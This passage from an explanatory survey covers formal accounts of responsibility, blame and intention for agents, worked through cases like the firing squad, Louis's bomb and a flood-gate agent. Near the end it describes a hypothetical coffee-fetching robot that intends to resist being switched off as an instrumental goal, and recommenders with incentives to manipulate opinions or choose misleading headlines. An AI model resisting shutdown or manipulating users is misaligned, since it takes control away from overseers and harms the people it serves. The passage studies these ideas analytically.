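Beckers fits all these definitions into one schema with three conditions: the agent had control over its act, the act caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. On his account, an AI system has control whenever its act results from its program running correctly. The belief condition is circular because it mentions responsibility, so each definition must specify what the agent should have tried to reduce. Braham and van Hees use the chance of causing the outcome, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the chance that the outcome occurs.

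The two usually go together, but Beckers constructs a case in which they conflict. Two switches connect a bomb to three detonators. Detonator 1 works if only the first switch is on, detonator 2 works if only the second is on, and detonator 3 works whenever the first is on. A different assassin controls each switch. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the first will turn his on.

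| Second assassin's choice | If the first switch is on (0.6) | If the first switch is off (0.4) | Chance of explosion | Chance that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the switch on | Explodes through detonator 3; he is not a cause | Explodes through detonator 2; he is a cause | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave it off | Explodes through detonators 1 and 3; he is a cause | No explosion | 0.6 | 0.6 |

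The second assassin turns on his switch, the first does not, and the bomb explodes. The second assassin caused the explosion and knowingly made it certain, but he is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition, because he chose the act with the lower chance of causing it. He is responsible under the rival condition, because he raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1.

The example depends on the odd claim that leaving a switch off can cause an explosion. Leaving the switch off does this through detonator 1, which never affects whether the bomb explodes, since detonator 3 works whenever detonator 1 does. Without detonator 1, leaving the switch off would have no chance of being a cause, and the two conditions would give the same result. They also give the same result in the kind of model that Braham and van Hees use, where the bomb explodes if either switch is on. Turning on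 the second switch is then sufficient by itself and is certain to be a cause. Beckers's case is therefore an objection to combining their condition on belief with a more detailed account of causation, though their model needs such an account for other reasons.

### The firing squad and the two-tier rule

The opposite problem arises when the outcome is certain. Each of ten highly trained marksmen in a firing squad believes that the prisoner will die whether or not he himself fires. No single shot changes the probability of death, so judging only by the chance of the outcome, nobody is responsible. Beckers rejects this result. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, each marksman is responsible because he could have avoided being a cause of the death by not firing.

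He therefore combines the conditions. An agent whose act caused an outcome is responsible if, by its own probabilities, some alternative satisfied one of the following:

- The alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
- The alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but would have been less likely to cause it.

The assassin at the second switch is responsible because leaving it off would have made an explosion less likely. In the firing squad, every marksman whose shot was a cause of death is responsible because, if he had held fire, death would have been just as likely but he would not have caused it.

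This repairs both cases, but it repairs the firing squad case only if death is exactly as likely whether the marksman fires or refuses. Suppose the prisoner will die with probability 0.99 if a particular marksman fires, and with probability 1 if he refuses, because a better shot would take his place. He fires and kills the prisoner. Refusing would have made death one percentage point more likely, so under this definition he is not responsible. That seems fair if he fired to give the prisoner a small chance of surviving, but not if he fired because he wanted the prisoner dead. The definition cannot distinguish the two because it takes no account of intention.

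### The degree of responsibility

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for an agent that is not responsible. Otherwise, let a be the act and o the outcome. Among the actions that make o least likely, let a″ be the one with the lowest chance of causing it. The degree is

d = Pr(o if a) − Pr(o if a″) + α × max(0, Pr(a causes o) − Pr(a″ causes o)).

The constant α sets how heavily the chance of causing the outcome is weighted relative to the chance of the outcome itself. The second assassin's degree of responsibility is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, since the other difference is negative and is not counted. For a marksman sure that his bullet will be among the causes of death, the first difference is 0 and the degree is α. Beckers gives no rule for choosing α, so the definition leaves open whether members of a firing squad are slightly or heavily responsible.

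An agent's degree also depends on what they expect other people to do. Suppose two snipers fire at once and kill their victim, but one nearly always shoots and the other hardly ever does. The reliable sniper has the higher degree because he could expect the victim to live if he held fire, whereas the hesitant one could not. If the reliable sniper gave his partner a 0.1 chance of shooting, and the partner gave him a 0.95 chance, the reliable sniper's degree is 0.9 + α and his partner's is 0.05 + α.

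If the farmhouse floods, the flood-gate agent's degree of responsibility is 0.9 + 0.9α, which is 1.35 when α is 0.5. Unlike a degree of blameworthiness, it can exceed 1. It is the same whether one describes the outcome as the farmhouse flooding or as at least one house flooding, because closing the gates by hand avoids both. Raising the cost of closing the gates from 12 to 1,200 would not change it either.

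Beckers deliberately leaves the drawbacks of the alternatives out of his definition of responsibility, which he regards as a weaker notion than blame. An agent is to blame for an outcome only if it is responsible for it, but a responsible agent may have a good excuse. A definition of blame, which he does not give, would also cover whether the outcome was harmful, what drawbacks the alternatives had and possibly what the agent intended. If a designer told a machine only to keep its responsibility for floods low, the machine would close the gates regardless of the drawbacks.

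### Dividing blame within a group

Judging the 100 fishermen by their chance of causing harm gives a different result from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, which assigned each of them almost no blame. Any ten who overfish are enough to wipe out the fish, and no group of ten would be enough without each of its members, so all of them are causes. Each could have avoided being a cause by fishing less. By the same reasoning, Braham and van Hees conclude that all the herders who ruin a shared pasture are responsible, except any whose families would starve if they held back.

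Their definition still leaves some outcomes for which nobody is responsible, which Braham and van Hees (2018) call "responsibility voids" in *Voids or Fragmentation*. In their example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible, because neither could have picked a place with a smaller chance of missing the other.

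Friedenberg and Halpern's method, which measures a group's blame before dividing it, can fill this void by considering what the friends could have arranged together. If a free phone call would have settled the place, the pair's blame is 0.5 and each friend's share is 0.25. They note that not everyone accepts such a division. The philosopher David Cooper compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the ingredients in combination, not in fixed amounts from each. He would presumably deny that individual shares must add up to the group's total. Courts do not always divide liability either. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one wrongdoer, who must then seek contributions from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern think this rule reflects considerations other than blame.

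Blaming a group also assumes that it makes sense to treat the group as an agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose treating a group as an agent when its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal.

### When nobody is responsible

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a group can be responsible for a decision even if none of its members is. In his example, three workers vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety device. The sacrifice goes ahead if separate majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims and so opposes the sacrifice, but every claim passes by two votes to one. Braham and van Hees reply in their 2009 draft that the workers' responsibility depends on what one can reasonably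 ask of a voter. All three are responsible if each could reasonably have voted no on every claim, whatever they believed, but none is if they had to vote sincerely.

Decision rules can prevent voids. However, Braham and van Hees prove in the 2018 paper that, for a large class of procedures without a dictator, ruling out voids means allowing "fragmentation", where people are responsible for different features of the same result. Suppose a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair's vote decides for Ben. Ben and Alice both work on social choice theory, while Charlie is an econometrician. Anyone who backed Alice is responsible for the job going to a social choice theorist, but not for its going to a man. The reverse is true for anyone who backed Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the appointment.

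Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter definition and obtain a stricter result. As in the example of the car and the lorry, an agent is responsible only if at some point it could have guaranteed prevention. For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone can see the earlier moves, they prove that a procedure always leaves somebody responsible if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that, however the process unfolds, at some point one agent can guarantee either answer. For example, a dean who can decide alone or pass the question to a committee is responsible even for what the committee decides, because the dean could have guaranteed the other answer.

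The theorem follows from considering the earliest point at which some agent can guarantee one answer, for example yes. If that agent cannot also guarantee no, it can keep steering towards yes, and the others may happen to move so that it never gains the power to guarantee no. No other agent can guarantee no while this one can guarantee yes. The process can therefore end in yes without anyone ever having been able to prevent it. Such an ending is impossible only if the agent could guarantee both answers at that earliest point.

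Naumov and Tao illustrate the gap with the launch of American nuclear missiles, which requires an order from the President and two officers turning keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If the President refuses to order a strike, nobody is responsible for the missiles not being launched, because the President could not guarantee that both officers would turn their keys. This gap arises because the definition requires a guarantee. Under Beckers's rule, a President who thought the officers might obey would be responsible, because refusing ensured that there would be no launch. Naumov and Tao conclude that avoiding both gaps and dictators requires a different notion of responsibility.

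Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) show in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* that, if the other agents behave as a causal model prescribes, a group's choices are an actual cause of an outcome, by Halpern's definition, if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent it. In their example, a detector spots an obstacle and signals a driving assistant, which brakes while the human driver is distracted. The detector and the assistant are each a cause of the car not crashing, because either could have made it crash while the other worked as designed.

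An agent may be able to prevent an outcome without knowing how. When Alice holds out a long and a short straw and Bob draws one, he always has a winning move but does not know which it is. Naumov and Tao therefore require that the agent knew how to prevent the outcome. Under this requirement, a procedure has no gap if, however it unfolds, some agent at some point knows how to guarantee either answer. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even the original theorem fails once there are three possible answers, because an agent may then be able to prevent any particular answer without being able to guarantee one.

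## Intention as the outcome that explains the choice

One marksman fires because it gives the prisoner a slim chance of living, and another fires out of hatred. Telling them apart requires knowing why each fired.

Several researchers answer that question by imagining that an outcome was certain to happen whatever the agent did. If some other action would then serve the agent at least as well as the one it chose, the agent acted for the sake of that outcome and so intended it. If the agent would still prefer its original action, the outcome does not explain the choice.

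*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if the money were certain to arrive anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. In legal terms, the test captures direct intent, or acting in order to bring about an outcome, and excludes side effects, even certain ones.

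The test concerns the intention with which an agent acts now, not an intention to act later. Even this narrower sense has no settled definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls consensus on a formal definition an open problem, and cites a standard textbook on multi-agent systems that described the attempt to find one as the road to hell.

### Removing outcomes from a decision diagram

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015), a study of how people judge trolley cases, first put the idea in computable form. It represents the agent's problem as an influence diagram, a causal diagram with separate nodes for decisions, states of the world and utilities. Solving the diagram gives the optimal policy, the choice at each decision node that maximises expected utility.

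The "best foreseen outcome" is the complete list of node values for which utility multiplied by probability is highest, given that the agent follows the optimal policy. In the plain trolley case, the five live in this outcome, which is worth 5, and the person on the side track dies, which is worth −1. The agent's intention is the smallest set of nodes, at these values, whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy. If the nodes for the five were removed, the agent would leave the lever alone, because pulling it slightly reduces utility, but it would still pull if only the nodes for the one were removed. It therefore intends to save the five but not to kill the one.

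Multiplying utility by probability is a problem because the ranking of outcomes then depends on where the utility scale has its zero. When the flood-gate agent diverts the water, the farmhouse stays dry with probability 0.1 and utility 0, for a product of 0, and floods with probability 0.9 and utility −10, for a product of −9. The best foreseen outcome is therefore a dry farmhouse, even though it is unlikely. Adding 50 to every utility does not change the agent's preferences, but the products become 5 and 36, so the best foreseen outcome is now a flooded farmhouse.

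*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) also finds it unclear what removing a node means. Its restatement instead forbids the node from taking its foreseen value and checks whether the optimal policy changes.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid both problems. They use causal models instead of influence diagrams, average over all the settings the agent considers possible, and hold outcomes fixed rather than removing them.

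### The variables an agent means to affect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first separate intending an action from intending an outcome. An agent intends an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to be better. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who could save himself by letting go of a rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's reading, the climber had no alternative at that moment, so he did not intend to let go, even though he might have chosen to a moment later.

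Their definition of intending an outcome first identifies the variables the agent means to affect, then the values the agent means them to take.

For the first step, let a be the action the agent took and let REF(a), the reference set, contain the alternatives with which one compares it. The agent intends to affect a variable if that variable belongs to some set O′ that meets two conditions:

- If every variable in O′ took the value that a would give it, some alternative in REF(a) would be at least as good as a.
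- No smaller part of O′ has this property.

In symbols, the first condition is

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′ with O′ as a would make it),

where the maximum is over the alternatives a′ in REF(a). When the effects of a are uncertain, one fixes O′ separately in each setting, at whatever value a would produce there.

The story of Louis shows why the definition needs sets of variables. Louis's cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing, so planting the bomb is worth 100, leaving aside the risk of jail. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting it would also be worth 100, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 0, so he would still plant it. Fixing both deaths would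 also make the bomb pointless, but the second condition rules out that set because fixing Rufus's death is enough by itself. Without that condition, every side effect would count as intended, because it could be added to a set that already contained the real goal.

Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to Louis. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the reverse is also true. Under a test that fixed only one death at a time, he would therefore intend neither. If both deaths are fixed, not planting the bomb is worth 100, the same as planting it. Fixing only one does not make the two options equal, so the smallest set that does contains both deaths, and Louis intends to affect each of them.

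By the same reasoning, a side effect can become a goal in the plain trolley case. Suppose the person on the side track is about to blow up ten others, and the agent loses 1 for every death. The agent loses 1 by pulling the lever and 15 by doing nothing. If the five were safe anyway, it would still lose 10 by doing nothing. If the bomber were going to die anyway, it would lose 6. Doing nothing is as good as pulling the lever only if both outcomes would happen anyway, so the agent intends both to save the five and to kill the bomber.

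The second condition gives odd results for minor motives. Suppose Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's is worth 5, and planting the bomb takes effort that he values at -10. Planting is then worth 95. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting would be worth 100, so Louis would not plant the bomb, and he therefore does not intend Sibella's death. If the effort were valued at only -2, planting would be worth 103, and Louis would plant the bomb even if Rufus were going to die anyway. He now intends both deaths, although he values each of them the same as before.

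### The alternatives in the reference set

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject an obvious choice of reference set, every action the agent did not take, because of an example in which a philanthropist, Daniel, cares equally about schools and clinics. Each school or clinic he supports is worth 1 to him, and running either of two programmes costs 1.

| Option | Schools | Clinics | Utility | Utility if schools were fixed at 5 | Utility if clinics were fixed at 4 |
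|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 (chosen) | 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Daniel would switch to programme 2 if five schools were certain to get support anyway, but he would stay with programme 1 if four clinics were. So when the reference set contains all the alternatives, he intends to support only the schools, which seems wrong for someone who cares about both. When the reference set contains only doing nothing, neither fixed outcome is enough to change his mind, but the two together are, because they give him a utility of 9. He therefore intends to support both.

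Doing nothing can also be the wrong comparison. In another case, an agent can save Tom and Jim but ruin its new shoes, save George and keep its shoes, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to the agent, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving Tom and Jim is therefore worth 8.5 and saving George is worth 9, so the agent saves George. If we compare this choice with doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George. If we compare it with saving Tom and Jim, the agent also intends to protect its shoes, because the double rescue would be worth 19 if the shoes were safe anyway, and the agent would choose it instead.

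Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the reference set vary. It may contain the default action, the least burdensome action, or the action society regards as morally right. If the agent took the default action, the set must contain a different one. They accept that people may disagree about which comparison is appropriate.

This makes an intention an answer to the question "why this rather than that?" Suppose a man takes a well-paid job that impresses his girlfriend when he could have had an equally well-paid job that pleased his parents. Compared with the other job, he takes it to impress his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he also takes it for the money. Both answers can be true, but a critic can bring out a discreditable intention by adding an alternative to the set, and a defender can hide it by leaving that alternative out. In the case of the shoes, the agent's selfish motive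 appears only if we think it should have considered saving two people.

### The value an agent means to bring about

A surgeon removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else could cure the cancer, and the patient dies. A single variable records whether the patient is cured or dies, and the surgeon meant to affect it, so the first step cannot show that the surgeon intended a cure rather than a death.

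In the second step of the definition, an agent intends to bring about the value o of a variable O if

- it intends to affect O,
- it considers o a possible result of its action, and
- no other value it considers possible has a higher expected utility.

The last clause requires, for every possible value o*,

Σ Pr(s) × u(world in s with O set to o) ≥ Σ Pr(s) × u(world in s with O set to o*).

In the longer version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper, a misprint puts o on both sides of this inequality, so every possible value would satisfy it. Ashton restates the inequality correctly. Death and cure are both possible results of the operation, and cure has the higher utility, so the surgeon intends to cure the patient even though the patient dies.

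An agent can intend an outcome that does not happen. As Ashton observes, this fits a legal system that punishes failed attempts and suits a machine that must check its plans for forbidden intentions before acting.

The definition also distinguishes the two marksmen. Firing leaves the prisoner a 0.01 chance of living, and refusing leaves none. If the marksman values the prisoner's life at 100, firing is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0. If the prisoner's fate were the same after refusing as after firing, refusing would also be worth 1. The marksman therefore intends to affect whether the prisoner lives. Because survival is the best outcome he considers possible, he intends the prisoner to survive, although he will almost certainly kill him.

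Hatred alone does not explain why the other marksman shoots, since refusing would make the prisoner's death slightly more likely. He must want something that refusing would not give him, such as killing the prisoner himself. A model with a variable for whose bullet kills the prisoner would show that he intends this.

### What the flood-gate agent intends

The agent diverts the water, which has an expected utility of −9. The table shows the expected utility of each alternative if one outcome were held as it would be after diverting. The agent intends to affect that outcome if an alternative's expected utility in the table is −9 or higher.

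| Outcome fixed as diverting would leave it | Utility of doing nothing | Utility of closing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | −50 | −12 |
| The village is dry | 0 | −12 |
| The farmhouse floods with probability 0.9 | −59 | −21 |
| There is no heavy labour | −50 | 0 |

The agent intends to keep the village dry when diverting is compared with doing nothing, because doing nothing would have no downside if the village were safe anyway. It intends to avoid the labour when diverting is compared with closing the gates by hand. If both alternatives are in the reference set, it intends both outcomes. The second step adds nothing here, because each of these variables has only one possible value if the agent diverts.

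The agent does not intend to flood the farmhouse under any of these comparisons, because holding the flood fixed makes each alternative worse. This would be true even if diverting were certain to flood the farmhouse. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for the same flood, however, was as high as 0.9.

If closing the gates cost only 5 instead, the agent would close them. Compared with doing nothing, it would again intend to keep the village dry. Compared with diverting, it would intend to keep the farmhouse dry, because diverting would be free if the farmhouse were safe anyway.

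Three outcome variables give only eight sets to check, but the number of sets doubles with each added variable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that testing for intention is, in the worst case, as hard as testing for actual causes. They expect practical cases to be easier, because usually only a few outcomes matter to an agent. If the smallest set never contains more than some fixed number of variables, the time needed for the test grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

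### Grades, lottery tickets and impossible worlds

A student studies for an exam. Studying itself is worth −1, but it brings good grades, worth 10, and the grades bring a job, also worth 10, so the total is 19. Intuitively, the student intends to get both the grades and the job.

The definition implies that she intends only the grades. If the job were certain anyway, not studying would be worth 10, which is not enough. If good grades were certain anyway, the job would follow from them and not studying would be worth 20. The grades are therefore enough by themselves, so any set that contains both the grades and the job is too large.

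Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who credit the example to Sander Beckers, respond by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring and attaching the first 10 to that feeling. Fixing the job alone or the feeling alone gives 10, and fixing both gives 20, so the student now intends to get the job. She still intends to get good grades, since they would bring both the job and the feeling. This is the right answer, but a modeller who did not already know it would have had no reason to add the variable. The loop version of the trolley problem raises the same difficulty about which variables to include.

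Requiring the best possible value also causes problems when success is unlikely. If the top prize in a lottery is $5,000,000, the definition implies that anyone who buys a ticket in order to win intends to win $5,000,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it more natural to say that the buyer hopes to win it. Similarly, they think a doctor whose operation has a 30% chance of complete remission hopes for that outcome. But the buyer would also be glad to win $10,000, and the doctor would be glad of a ten-year remission. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest that a definition of hoping might cover all reasonably good outcomes. Ashton also finds the demand for the best possible outcome extreme.

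Low probability alone can't explain why the lottery case is odd. Ashton's requirements for a legal definition of intent, as Ward and colleagues summarise them, say that a directly intended result need only be foreseeable, because otherwise people could freely commit crimes that had a low chance of success. Someone who shoots at an enemy from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to hit him. The gambler, unlike this shooter, can't influence the draw after buying the ticket, but the definition doesn't account for that difference.

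A further objection is that the test relies on impossible worlds. To find out what the flood-gate agent intends, one supposes that it does nothing, the river rises and the village still stays dry. In Ashton's example, a man blows up his plane for the insurance, and one supposes that the insurer pays although the plane never exploded. Ashton doubts that utilities for such worlds make sense. If the man values the payment only when it follows an explosion, his utility function already contains causal information, and whether he intends the explosion depends on how that function is written. The flood-gate agent's utility is a sum of separate costs, so it has a definite value for every combination of outcomes, but a system that learned its preferences from actual events might have no stable preferences about impossible ones.

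### Outcomes the agent cannot influence

Ward and colleagues find a different fault in the second step. In their example, a recommendation algorithm chooses what to show a user and gains utility when the user watches. The user watches anything that matches their tastes or is addictive. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm a high reward, although what it shows doesn't affect whether this happens.

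Suppose that an awake viewer is worth 1, a sleeping one is worth 3, and the user falls asleep with probability 0.1. Showing addictive content is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Showing content the user dislikes is worth only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, because the user stops watching if awake. If the user would watch the disliked content just as they would the addictive content, it would also be worth 1.2, so the algorithm intends to affect viewing. The best outcome it considers possible is a sleeping viewer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore implies that the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep, which it cannot influence, and does not intend the user to watch while awake, which is the reason it chose addictive content.

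The repair is to drop the second step and make the first more selective. Instead of fixing an outcome in every setting, one fixes it only in a chosen group of settings, and the group must be as small as possible. Ward and colleagues also apply the test to whole policies instead of single actions. Let π be the agent's policy. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a particular setting if there is a set of variables that includes the outcome, with a group of settings for each variable, such that

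- the setting in question belongs to the group for that outcome,
- some alternative policy would be at least as good as π if each variable took the value π gives it throughout its group, and
- no smaller set of variables or smaller group of settings would be enough.

For the recommender, fixing viewing only in the settings where the user is awake makes the disliked content worth 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, which is enough. Adding the settings where the user is asleep changes nothing, so the group excludes them. The algorithm therefore intentionally causes an awake user to watch, but does not intentionally cause a sleeping user to do anything.

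The definition also allows an agent to intend different things in different settings. A spy who wants enemy submarines to hit mines signals them to go east or west, depending on where the mines are. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to head toward the mines, the spy did not intentionally cause that.

Requiring the smallest group of settings gives the wrong result for the flood-gate agent. If the village were certain to stay dry only in the setting where diverted water would reach the farmhouse, which has probability 0.9, doing nothing would be worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−50) = −5. This is better than diverting, which is worth −9, so the smallest group excludes the other setting. By this definition, the agent intentionally keeps the village dry if the farmhouse floods, but not if the water drains away harmlessly. That cannot be right, because the agent had the same reason for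 diverting the water in both settings, and diverting it worked in both.

The recommender does not have this problem. It loses nothing by showing addictive content, so only a guarantee in every setting where the user is awake would make up for what the disliked content would lose. The flood-gate agent's action has an expected cost of 9, and a guarantee that leaves out one unlikely setting can still be worth more than avoiding that cost. A better rule might drop only the settings where the outcome would have been the same anyway. That would still exclude the sleeping user but include both settings in the flood-gate case.

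### Intending and causing

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. This follows from the requirement to use the smallest group of settings. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some setting, even with the other chosen variables fixed, then guaranteeing the outcome there would make no difference, and the setting would drop out of the group. So in every remaining setting, the outcome must depend on the decision while the other chosen variables keep their actual values, as Halpern's definition of an actual cause requires.

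Another story shows why the words "in the agent's own causal model" matter. Louis is driving to kill his uncle and is so nervous that he loses control of his car. He runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are two different people, and hitting the pedestrian does not advance his plan. He caused his uncle's death and wanted it, but did not intentionally cause it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same result because Louis would have preferred not to hit anyone on the road, so he did not intend the action.

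From their theorem, Ward and colleagues conclude that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have been the same under every policy. This is right about the sleeping user but too strong in general, as Frankfurt's case shows. Suppose Smith's death is worth 10 to Jones, poisoning him costs Jones 1, and shooting him, as Black would otherwise persuade Jones to do, costs 5. Smith dies in either case. Poisoning is worth 9 and refraining is worth 5. The possible guarantees have these effects on the value of refraining:

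- If only the death is certain, Black still persuades Jones to shoot, and refraining is worth 5.
- If only Black's inaction is certain, Smith lives, and refraining is worth 0.
- If both are certain, refraining is worth 10.

The smallest set that removes the reason for poisoning therefore contains both Black's inaction and Smith's death, so Jones intentionally causes the death even though it was inevitable. This verdict seems right, which means that the definition works better than the conclusion drawn from it, and that the theorem needs Halpern's test of causation instead of the but-for test.

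### Instrumental goals and the paths that lead to utility

The test treats means as intended, as well as ends. Suppose the flood-gate model also had a variable for whether the river flows into the side channel, which keeps the village dry and threatens the farmhouse. If the river were going to flow into the channel anyway, doing nothing would be worth −9, the same as diverting. The agent therefore intends the river to enter the channel, though it doesn't value this for its own sake. The definition asks for an alternative that is at least as good, rather than strictly better, because of ties like this one.

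Researchers in AI safety call such means instrumental goals. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot tasked with fetching coffee must get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If any of these steps were certain to succeed without the robot's effort, the robot could leave that step out of its plan. It therefore intends all of them, including staying switched on, although its designers gave it only the goal of fetching coffee.

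A diagram alone is sometimes enough to rule out an outcome as intended. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision to the outcome, and on from the outcome to the agent's utility. Bob's fire destroys Alice's car, but no arrow leads from the car to anything Bob cares about, so he cannot intend its destruction. Ward and colleagues also prove a converse, that for any diagram with such a path, there are equations and probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome.

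A path from the decision through an outcome to the agent's utility shows only that the agent might intend that outcome. In the flood-gate diagram, such a path runs through the farmhouse, but the agent does not intend the flood because losing the house lowers its utility by 10. The diagram alone is therefore enough to rule out intent for harms the agent is indifferent to, but not for harms it would rather avoid.

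*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the same test in an earlier concept, the "instrumental control incentive". An agent has this incentive over a variable if it could change its utility by influencing that variable separately from everything else. The paper's example is also a recommender, whose posts affect a user's opinions and, through them, the number of clicks. This path makes an incentive to manipulate opinions possible, and it would disappear if the designers instead calculated the reward from the opinions the user held beforehand.

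Ward and colleagues take the shared test to show that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals. Intentions and control incentives still differ in particular cases, because an agent may find it useful to control an outcome that does not explain its choice. When the flood-gate agent diverts the water, it has a control incentive over the farmhouse, since it would gain 9 if it could keep the farmhouse dry without changing anything else. It also has control incentives over the village and the labour, and these are the only two it intends to affect.

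*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the definition to exclude accidental misleading from deception, but judges intent by whether a system was given its architecture in order to cause the outcome. The designers' reasons therefore count, rather than the system's. For example, a company might build a recommender only to predict what people enjoy, and the finished system might still choose false headlines because they keep people watching. Under the original definition, the system would intend people to watch, and might intend to mislead them as a means, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

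### Actions that make sense only as part of a plan

An action can look terrible unless one knows what the agent will do next. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues invented a trolley case with two levers. The trolley is heading for one person. The first lever sends it onto a side track with five people on it, and the second sends it from there onto an empty track. Pulling only the first lever kills five people instead of one, but pulling both saves everyone.

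Pulling the first lever is hard to defend by its immediate effect, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues apply their test to the whole policy. If the one person were not there, the agent would not pull the first lever, and if the five were not there, it would not pull the second. The agent who pulls the first lever therefore intends to save all six people and to pull the second lever.

Ward and colleagues likewise define intention for a policy, though their formal results cover a single decision, such as the choice of a policy at the start. They argue that choosing a policy commits the agent to its later actions. A person who has pulled the first lever may still panic, get distracted or reconsider before reaching the second, and the calculation does not account for this.

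## Intention as commitment to a plan

Under the counterfactual definition, an agent intends the outcome that explains its choice. This leaves out what keeps the agent committed to a plan once it has begun, which is central to the philosopher Bratman's theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). For Bratman, an intention is a commitment within a plan and cannot be reduced to the agent's beliefs and desires.

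The reductive view that Bratman rejects starts from actions. If a man raises his arm because he wants a cab and believes that this will signal for one, his intention is nothing more than that belief and desire explaining the movement. Intentions about the future fit this view less well, since someone can intend to fly home in two days and die tomorrow, having done nothing about it. Such an intention is more than a strong desire with a belief attached, because the person has settled what to do, which a desire leaves open. In *Moore on Intention and Volition* (1994), Bratman grants that beliefs and desires may be enough to explain what a cat does, but adult humans also make plans, and he thinks that a theory of intention should start from those plans.

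### Three tests for an intended outcome

Bratman's own example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, after meeting an old friend in the afternoon. These intentions do three things:

- They pose problems. He has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, and to fill in the rest of the plan as the time approaches.
- They rule out conflicting plans. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he is meeting his friend. That leaves a cab or a bus, which he compares on speed, convenience and cost.
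- They make him keep track of success. If he misses the first cab, he tries to get another.

Intentions also need some stability, because people have limited time and attention for deliberating, and someone who kept reconsidering every plan could not coordinate with anyone.

A merely foreseen effect does none of these things. In an example that Bratman takes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, a driver squeezes into a tight parking space, knowing that this will scratch the next car. The driver does not look for a way to scratch it, and would not reject a plan that avoided the damage. If the car escaped unscratched, the driver would not go back to scratch it.

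Bratman still says that the driver scratches the car *intentionally*. In his usage, people do some things intentionally without intending them, because they go ahead knowing what will happen. Ward and colleagues, by contrast, use "intentionally causes" only for intended outcomes. Bratman does not claim that the distinction settles any moral question. In a passage on the two bombers, reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he says that his main interest is the psychology behind the doctrine of double effect.

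### If the farmhouse stays dry

The flood-gate agent's aim of keeping the village dry passes all three tests. The agent had to find a way to achieve it. It would turn down any other task that required the side channel to stay shut. If the channel jammed, it would close the gates by hand, since losing 12 is better than losing 50.

With probability 0.1, the diverted water drains away and the farmhouse stays dry. An agent that wanted to ruin the farmer would check on it and send more water down the channel until the house flooded. This agent could do the same, but it does nothing, because a flood would lower its utility by 10. It would also accept free sandbags for the farmhouse. It therefore does not intend the flood, which agrees with the counterfactual definition.

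The two approaches disagree about whether the agent intends to avoid heavy labour. Under the counterfactual definition, it does when diverting the water is compared with closing the gates. But the agent takes on the labour as soon as the channel jams, so it was never committed to avoiding it. Saving effort was a reason for preferring one plan to another.

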